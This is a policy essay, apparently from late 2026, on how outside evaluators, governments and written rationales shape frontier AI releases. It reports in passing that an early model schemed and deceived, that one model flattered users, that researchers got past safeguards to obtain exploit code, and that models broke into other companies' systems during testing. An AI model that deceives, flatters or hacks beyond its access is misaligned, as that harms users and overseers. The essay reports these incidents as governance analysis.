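Readers could not check most of METR's case. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

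Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the choice also protects its business, as do its classifiers against competing developers. Anthropic could test its explanation by showing the full evidence to someone who does not build AI models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions in exchange, but suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

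On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede that the August report had been wrong.

METR may have contributed to this change, but the timing does not prove it. Anthropic had already written in a filing about a week earlier that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had also seen METR's text before publication, since it chose the redactions. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the public report and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. The change was in how Anthropic described its own progress, not in a decision to withhold or restrict a model.

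### When a reviewer objects before release

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included an assessment by Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory that tests models for deception. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of the model, either inside the company or outside, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic's own researchers had found similar problems. The company continued training and released a later version, in which it said the problems were largely fixed.

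Anthropic therefore did not release the version Apollo objected to, though it would probably have kept working on an unfinished model anyway. Apollo had reviewed the model early enough for Anthropic to act on its advice before release. The METR reviews published weeks or months after a launch did not give developers that chance.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite a milder warning from some of its expert testers, who felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it because the measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company acknowledged that launching it had been the wrong decision and said that in future it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements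 looked good.

The testers could not stop the launch, and OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the quantitative results. OpenAI could still withdraw this model after release, unlike gpt-oss, whose weights are public.

Other changes to releases are harder to attribute to reviewers. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was much larger than any of these, but the company attributes it to its own test results. It also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and included their results in its overall risk assessment. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed a model over safety concerns, but it is not clear whether a reviewer asked for the delay or the company's leaders decided on it.

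Reviewers may also have more influence than outsiders can see. If an employee persuades a manager to postpone an unannounced launch, the public may never hear about it. Publicising such cases would make a company look careful, but it would also reveal that the company nearly released something dangerous.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's public safety reports for 12 launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next was part of the problem. He wanted the leading laboratories to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

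Robinson also objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He repeated that the company's "culture is broken" in an interview for Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

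Robinson's account deserves weight because he saw how the reports were connected to the launches. But it is one former employee's judgement, and the quoted passages don't identify a launch that went ahead over a reviewer's objection. His complaint about pace suggests that a report can lose its influence more simply, when the company chooses the launch date before the report is finished. The author then has to finish by that date, and only a sufficiently serious result will delay the launch.

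### Access, time and permission to publish

METR's work shows how much an outside reviewer depends on the developer. The terms have varied a great deal, even within 2026.

| METR's work | What METR could use | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss method (OpenAI, 2025) | A draft paper, data descriptions, transcripts and a meeting | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch (September 2026) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 business days of access to the model | Anthropic could review and edit it |
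| August report, section on misalignment (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact it |
| Acceleration of AI research (November 2026) | Eleven weeks at the company, internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

Developers did not use all of these powers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments did not change their conclusions. OpenAI did ask METR to remove one passage from its gpt-oss review. That passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential, to show how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear thresholds. The passage would have helped readers see whether METR's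 review had changed anything.

An unused veto can still affect what a reviewer writes. A reviewer who expects to need access again next year has a reason to phrase criticism gently, and readers can't tell whether that happened. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which removes one source of pressure. But it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, and Anthropic still decides whether METR gets access for assessments.

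Reviewers can find less when they have little time. METR (2026) had ten days to review Mythos 5.1. It ran a small number of tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic and its own knowledge of earlier models. If Anthropic had overlooked a dangerous ability, METR would have been unlikely to find it. A review like this is useful for checking whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but it does not replace a second full set of tests.

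In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed such assessments in September 2026, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to one. Anthropic went further in October, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It gave six METR staff company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

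Embedding evaluators in a company helps most with problems that the developer would not think to mention in a briefing, or would rather leave out. This kind of access let METR compare the public and private estimates of acceleration. But evaluators who share an office with the staff for months may adopt their assumptions, and the more confidential material they see, the less they can explain to anyone else. Rotating the evaluators, or having colleagues outside the company check their conclusions, might help with the shared assumptions. The right to disclose redactions helps with the confidentiality problem.

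Embedding evaluators in the company may help release decisions most by letting them review models earlier. METR's November review concerned models that Anthropic had in mid-July, almost four months earlier. Embedded evaluators could read a draft assessment before the Responsible Scaling Officer accepts it, and object while the company can still change the model, the safeguards or the list of users. For this to work, Anthropic would have to ask them whether it should release the model and wait for their answer. OpenAI did not ask METR that question about gpt-oss.

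## What must developers justify to governments, and can governments stop a release?

METR could review Anthropic's models only on terms that Anthropic accepted. Governments can set the terms themselves by requiring developers to explain a release and punishing those that refuse. The European Union now requires a detailed written justification. The US federal government has no such requirement, but in June 2026 it forced one model off the market and delayed another.

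### The European Union's model report

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. Developers can meet these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies.

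Under the code, a developer sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced it.

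This is close to a complete release rationale, and the second item could serve as a re-evaluation condition. Neither OpenAI's GPT-2 announcements nor the release section of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card contained anything this specific.

The timing is less demanding, since the report is due by the day of launch and the developer does not have to wait for a reply before launching. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report with its reasons that day and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore read the conclusion three weeks before it sees most of the evidence, and the public gets a summary at most.

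The European Commission's review is binding, but only after release, which is largely too late for open weights. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

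### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it weighs risks when deciding to release a model. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved in it. The developer doesn't have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which discourages companies from inventing a justification.

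New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes similar duties to publish a framework, with a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that the governor negotiated dropped the ban.

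Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). A company would know in advance that an auditor could find it had ignored its own framework. But a yearly audit is too slow to affect most releases directly. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in less than five months.

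| Rule | What the developer must write | When | Main readers | What government can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Why the risks are acceptable, with evidence | By launch, with a short extension for the full report | AI Office | Evaluate or restrict the model; fine the developer |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework and a summary of each model's risk assessment | Summary by launch; most incidents within 15 days | The public; state officials for incidents | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
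| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports | From 2027; incidents within 72 hours | The public; state officials for incidents | Fine up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar documents, plus an annual independent audit | From 2027; audits from 2028 | The public and the auditor | Enforce the duties, but not approve releases |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No written justification | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Federal agencies | Test the model if the developer agrees |

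These laws mostly don't apply to universities or small groups. The full duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California requires a shorter report from smaller developers, but only if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That much computing costs about $140 million if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The EU exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

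Computing thresholds spare small groups much paperwork, but computing is a poor measure of danger for specialised models. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. Another team could train a similar model on dangerous viruses without having to explain itself to any of these governments.

The state duties may not last either. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

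### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

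Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The government would therefore get access before gated release as well as before public release. But the order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

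An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), called the reduction a minor win for the technology industry. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had postponed the signing in May, reportedly after calls from industry leaders and David Sacks, his former AI czar.

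The order does not call for developers to justify a release or for the government to explain a designation. Designation depends on cyber ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies further problems: major developers may decline to take part, the review period may be too short to find the risks, and a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

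### The government takes Fable 5 off the market

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In a statement that day, Anthropic wrote that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had presented evidence only verbally.

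The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If the tests were sound, the technique added almost no risk, because attackers could already use those models.

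The government could still have worried that the same technique would unlock something worse. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they agreed both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

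The government kept a model from the public for nearly three weeks, and the model came back with a stricter classifier that also blocks harmless coding requests more often. No conference, ethics panel or invited reviewer has changed a frontier model's release as much against the developer's wishes. But the government acted on a company's report, and CAISI's favourable assessment of the old safeguards makes it harder to see why the shutdown was necessary.

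The legal basis was also doubtful. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that these rules fit an AI model badly, partly because the responsible bureau holds that potential access alone is not a release of technology. The Trump administration had already rescinded, in May 2025, a rule that would have listed model weights as a controlled item.

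Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The criticism is fair even if the government's concern was sincere. Anthropic had published its reasons for the release, and the government overruled the company without publishing its own reasons. Anthropic still supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a clear and transparent process.

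### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

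OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that OpenAI instead gave a preview to about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because the government could refuse a company access only if its approval was required.

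The administration gave what Axios called a "green light" on 8 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the general release followed the next day. The request had delayed OpenAI by 13 days. Neither side has published a test result from that period that changed the model or its safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay achieved anything.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that companies cannot freely refuse such requests after what happened to Anthropic. The Center regularly criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the other side of politics, reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic.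 That weakens the claim that fear alone explains OpenAI's cooperation. Still, a company that had just watched a competitor lose its best product would be reckless to ignore a request from the same government.

Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without authority from an existing or new law, and a licence might face free-speech objections. Informal requests avoid both problems, and officials don't have to give reasons that a company could challenge.

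### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August, but did not plan to publish it, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

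Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework, based on accounts from people who attended or heard about the briefings. The framework excludes open models and applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. While the government reviews a model, the framework restricts which employees can use it and requires secure storage and detailed records of access.

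That exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds. The government could have Fable 5 switched off after its launch, but it could not recall open weights, so a review before release matters most for open models. There may be good reasons for the exclusion, such as competition with Chinese open models, but the public cannot read them.

Secrecy also favours the companies that attended. Critics warn that the government may be deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A coalition from left and right has asked the White House to publish the document (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A start-up that hasn't seen the rules can hardly decide whether to volunteer for them. The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests classified, since developers could train models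 to do well on them, but that doesn't justify hiding who must apply, how long a review takes or how to dispute the result.

GPT-6 Astra is the only model whose developer has clearly confirmed a review after the briefings. Sam Altman told Axios that the process was productive and voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Google also gave the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, but its announcement did not mention the framework.

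OpenAI had itself already delayed Astra. In August the company's tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards before the company continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then told the administration about the delay. A written rule did affect this release, but the rule was OpenAI's. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) gave seven main points about the model's safety, including the finding that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The overview does not mention the government review, so readers cannot learn from it what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

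### What government testers have changed

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also depends on developers' consent.

Both bodies have helped improve safeguards. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them models, internal tools and details of the companies' defences in 2025. That September, OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take control of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. The agent was already public, so the test did not affect the decision to release it.

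AISI's staff spend much of their time trying to break safeguards in this way. In May 2026 they got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In April the institute had published a test of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The result agreed with Anthropic's own tests, which had led the company to restrict the model.

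AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, and Britain had no power to require it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to submit the model, although US organisations had access. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. Conner leaves open whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic refused by choice or was following American rules.

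CAISI, the American body, has also lost some of its public role. Administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the June order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Gizmodo summarises in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Companies can still act on what CAISI tells them privately, but without the reports the public has to rely on a developer's description of the results, as it does for CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the country should demand verifiable evidence instead of relying on faith in institutions.

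So far, no government's own test result is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model from going on sale. Governments have changed releases mainly by threatening or using other powers. Some tests may have had more influence in private.

### Danger before release

A rule that applies at release can miss harm that a model does during development or testing. By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. The federal framework does little about this, because officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Submitting models late makes the tests more realistic, but staff may have already used the model for months.

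California comes closer to covering internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. State officials can read the summaries but cannot order a company to stop. In Europe the matter is unsettled. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg story, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their escaped agents as soon as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

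Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to object. Amodei opposes a general pause.

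According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic could afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new rival. But the waiting period would hold back the leading laboratories most, because they have the strongest models to use. It would protect them only if the law also made it harder for others to catch up, for example by imposing expensive requirements on much weaker models.

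The secret federal framework already gives established companies an advantage because they know rules that their smaller competitors can't read. A law with public thresholds would be fairer in that respect. It would still have to specify what evidence the government needs to block a training run, and officials would have to put their reasons in writing, which they did not do when they took Fable 5 away from its users.

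## Does having to write reasons down change the decision?

A government that requires developers to justify a release in writing presumably hopes the requirement will make them decide more carefully, as well as inform officials. Psychologists have tested a similar idea in the laboratory since the 1970s. Medical researchers and US federal agencies have worked for decades under rules that require them to state their goals or reasons. Whether writing reasons down changes the decision depends largely on when people write them and who reads them.

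### Accountability in the laboratory

Psychologists call the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others accountability. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research showing that it can improve people's judgement, make no difference or make it worse. It helps mainly when people know before they form an opinion that they may have to justify it, and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, value accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached the decision than how it turned out. People who have to explain a choice they have already made tend to focus on defending it.

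This makes intuitive sense. People who know what their audience wants to hear can say it, while those who don't know have to prepare for different kinds of objections. And people who have already taken a position look weak or foolish if they abandon it. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the review, told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve people's judgement, and that the useful ones are "quite specialized, carefully crafted".

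Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, ran one of the experiments behind this conclusion. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told some of this second group that the other person was liberal, told some that the person was conservative, and told the rest nothing about the person's views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others wrote them down afterwards.

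The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. Another who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3. The scale for positions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position taken first | Average position, thoughts written first |
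|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who expected to face someone whose views they didn't know wrote more complex thoughts than people whose answers were confidential if they wrote before taking a position, and simpler thoughts if they took a position first. The order made little difference when answers were confidential, so taking a position made people defensive only if they also had an audience. If the same is true of companies, a private memo written after a release decision may be more candid than the published version.

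Before taking a position, all the participants knew whether they would have to defend it, so advance notice did not stop them from writing defensively once they had committed. A developer that publishes a system card with every model is in a similar situation if it decides to release the model before writing the card. The participants may have thought carefully beforehand and then written down only the reasons that supported their choice. The experiment cannot rule this out because it measured what they wrote.

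The last column matters most for release decisions. People who faced an unknown audience thought in more complex ways, but their average position hardly moved. That average can hide individuals who moved in opposite directions. People who knew the audience's views shifted towards them, which accounted for most of the visible effect on decisions. AI developers usually have a good idea of what their readers want, since customers want access and regulators want reassurance.

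### How well the findings have held up

The broad claim that accountability affects people is well supported. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions. It also warns that the findings do not always carry over to public bodies. They also may not carry over to AI companies, where many people work on a release for months and have a lot of money at stake.

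Some of the more specific findings look weaker. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that people who had to explain how they made their decisions put less money into a failing project, while those who had to answer for the results tended to put in more. But Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, that researchers later copied the original procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They tried again with stronger pressure and more participants, and still found none. If the 1992 finding held, it would be a good reason to ask AI developers about their process and not only about what went wrong.

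Evidence for an older result is also mixed. Staw reported in 1976 that people put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports no such effect among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. These studies tested responsibility for a choice rather than written reasons, but both are suspected of leading people to defend past decisions.

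Two other experiments tested written explanations more directly. Their 254 participants, in Berlin and Basel, learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. Some had to explain a few of their estimates in writing so that a stranger could reproduce them. They felt a little less confident just after explaining, but their estimates were no more accurate than those of the other participants. Those who wrote better explanations were not better at the task either. Deciding whether to publish a model's weights is a very different task, but there too, a well-written rationale may not be a sign of good judgement.

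Professionals may use their explanations differently from laboratory volunteers. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock told Beck that there is a big gap between the laboratory and politics, because politicians are skilled at making a rash decision look bold or a timid one look cautious. Large AI companies also employ people with this skill.

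Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, explain how scrutiny can make decisions worse even when everyone behaves rationally. The public often can't tell whether an official made the right choice, so it asks whether a good official would typically make that choice. An official who wants to keep the job then has a reason to make it, even if they believe another would serve the public better. Gersen and Stephenson call one form of this pandering, where an official chooses a popular policy they think is wrong. Another is persistence, where an official keeps a failing policy because changing it would look like admitting a mistake.

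An AI developer might withhold a fairly harmless model because people expect a responsible company to withhold something now and then. It might also keep a dangerous model on sale because withdrawing it would discredit the report it published at launch. Gersen and Stephenson suggest reducing scrutiny of some decisions, or adding a second overseer who can correct for the public's mistakes, though they warn that an overseer can also make the problem worse.

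### Clinical trials that name their goal in advance

When medical researchers register a trial, they publicly record its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Without that record, they could measure many outcomes and later present the most favorable one as the goal. If they test a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent effect is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

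Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Investigators had registered all the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

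In 12 of the 25 later trials, the investigators found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If they had been free to choose their goal afterwards, they could have claimed success in nearly half of the trials, close to the earlier rate.

However, other things changed besides registration. The institute became more directly involved in running its trials, journals demanded fuller reporting, and ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a change in placebo use as the explanation, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. They say their study cannot show that registration caused the decline.

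By the dates Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, the year the public registry opened, so their investigators must have registered partway through. Registering late could still have stopped them from changing the goal once they saw the results, but it is a weaker commitment than the comparison suggests. I think registration probably explains part of the fall, but that nobody can tell from these figures how much.

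Registering a trial's goals also does little unless someone compares them with the published paper. The COMPare project, led by the Oxford doctor Ben Goldacre, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found only nine that had reported their outcomes properly. The other teams had left out outcomes they had promised to report, or added new ones without saying so.

Registering a drug trial limits what researchers can claim about the drug, but it doesn't change how well the drug works. Doctors and regulators then decide what to do with the claim. Similarly, a developer that committed in advance to a test and a maximum score could still release a model that exceeded the score, but it could not quietly switch to a more convenient test.

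### Impact statements and cost estimates

American agencies have had to write about the consequences of their decisions for much longer than AI developers have. Since 1970 they have had to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. They must describe the alternatives, including doing nothing. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that the law forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions, so an agency that reports that a dam will destroy a valley may still build it.

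Environmental impact statements have grown long. According to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages and took agencies an average of about four and a half years to complete. Agencies include much of this material to protect themselves in court, where opponents may argue that they overlooked something. Congress responded in 2023 by limiting most statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices.

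There is some evidence that projects changed too. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, the political scientist Serge Taylor argued that the law worked largely by bringing environmental specialists into the agencies. Engineers had to take these colleagues seriously because outside groups could sue if the analysis was poor. On this account, the statement mattered less than the arguments staff had while still planning the project.

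Agencies also change projects to avoid writing a full statement. If they reduce the expected damage until it no longer counts as significant, they can publish a much shorter assessment. The law professor Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2002 that this was a benefit of the law, but that agencies rarely checked whether the promised measures had worked. A rule that required a long rationale only for dangerous AI releases might have a similar effect. Some developers would add safeguards to avoid writing one, and others would find a way to describe the model as less dangerous.

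Since 1981, presidents have required most agencies to write a regulatory impact analysis, which compares costs and benefits, before they issue a major regulation. A White House office reviews the draft and can send it back. In the best-known success, analysts at the Environmental Protection Agency found that the benefits of removing lead from petrol would far exceed the costs. In 1985 the agency cut the permitted amount by about 90%.

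Researchers disagree about how typical that case is. The economist Richard Morgenstern edited a 1997 collection of 12 case studies from the agency, which credited the analysis with improving every one of the rules, but the cases were selected. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the wider evidence in 2008 and found little sign that the analyses had greatly improved regulation overall, partly because many were poor. That same year, Richard Williams, a former government economist, interviewed other government economists, who described officials choosing a rule first and then expecting an analysis to support it.

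So a legally required analysis can inform the decision in one office and have no effect on it in another. The lead analysts had an answer before the agency had settled on a limit, but many of the economists Williams interviewed were asked for theirs too late to influence the decision.

### Why courts reject late reasons

US courts have dealt with post hoc justification since at least 1943, when the Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a utility company's managers profit from shares they bought while the Commission was considering the company's reorganisation. It based the refusal on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, which the Supreme Court thought the Commission had misread. The government's lawyers defended the order on different grounds, citing the Commission's own experience, but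 the Court would judge the order only by the reasons the Commission gave when it issued the order.

The Commission then reconsidered the case and reached the same result for new reasons, which it explained better. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, so the managers had delayed the outcome by four years.

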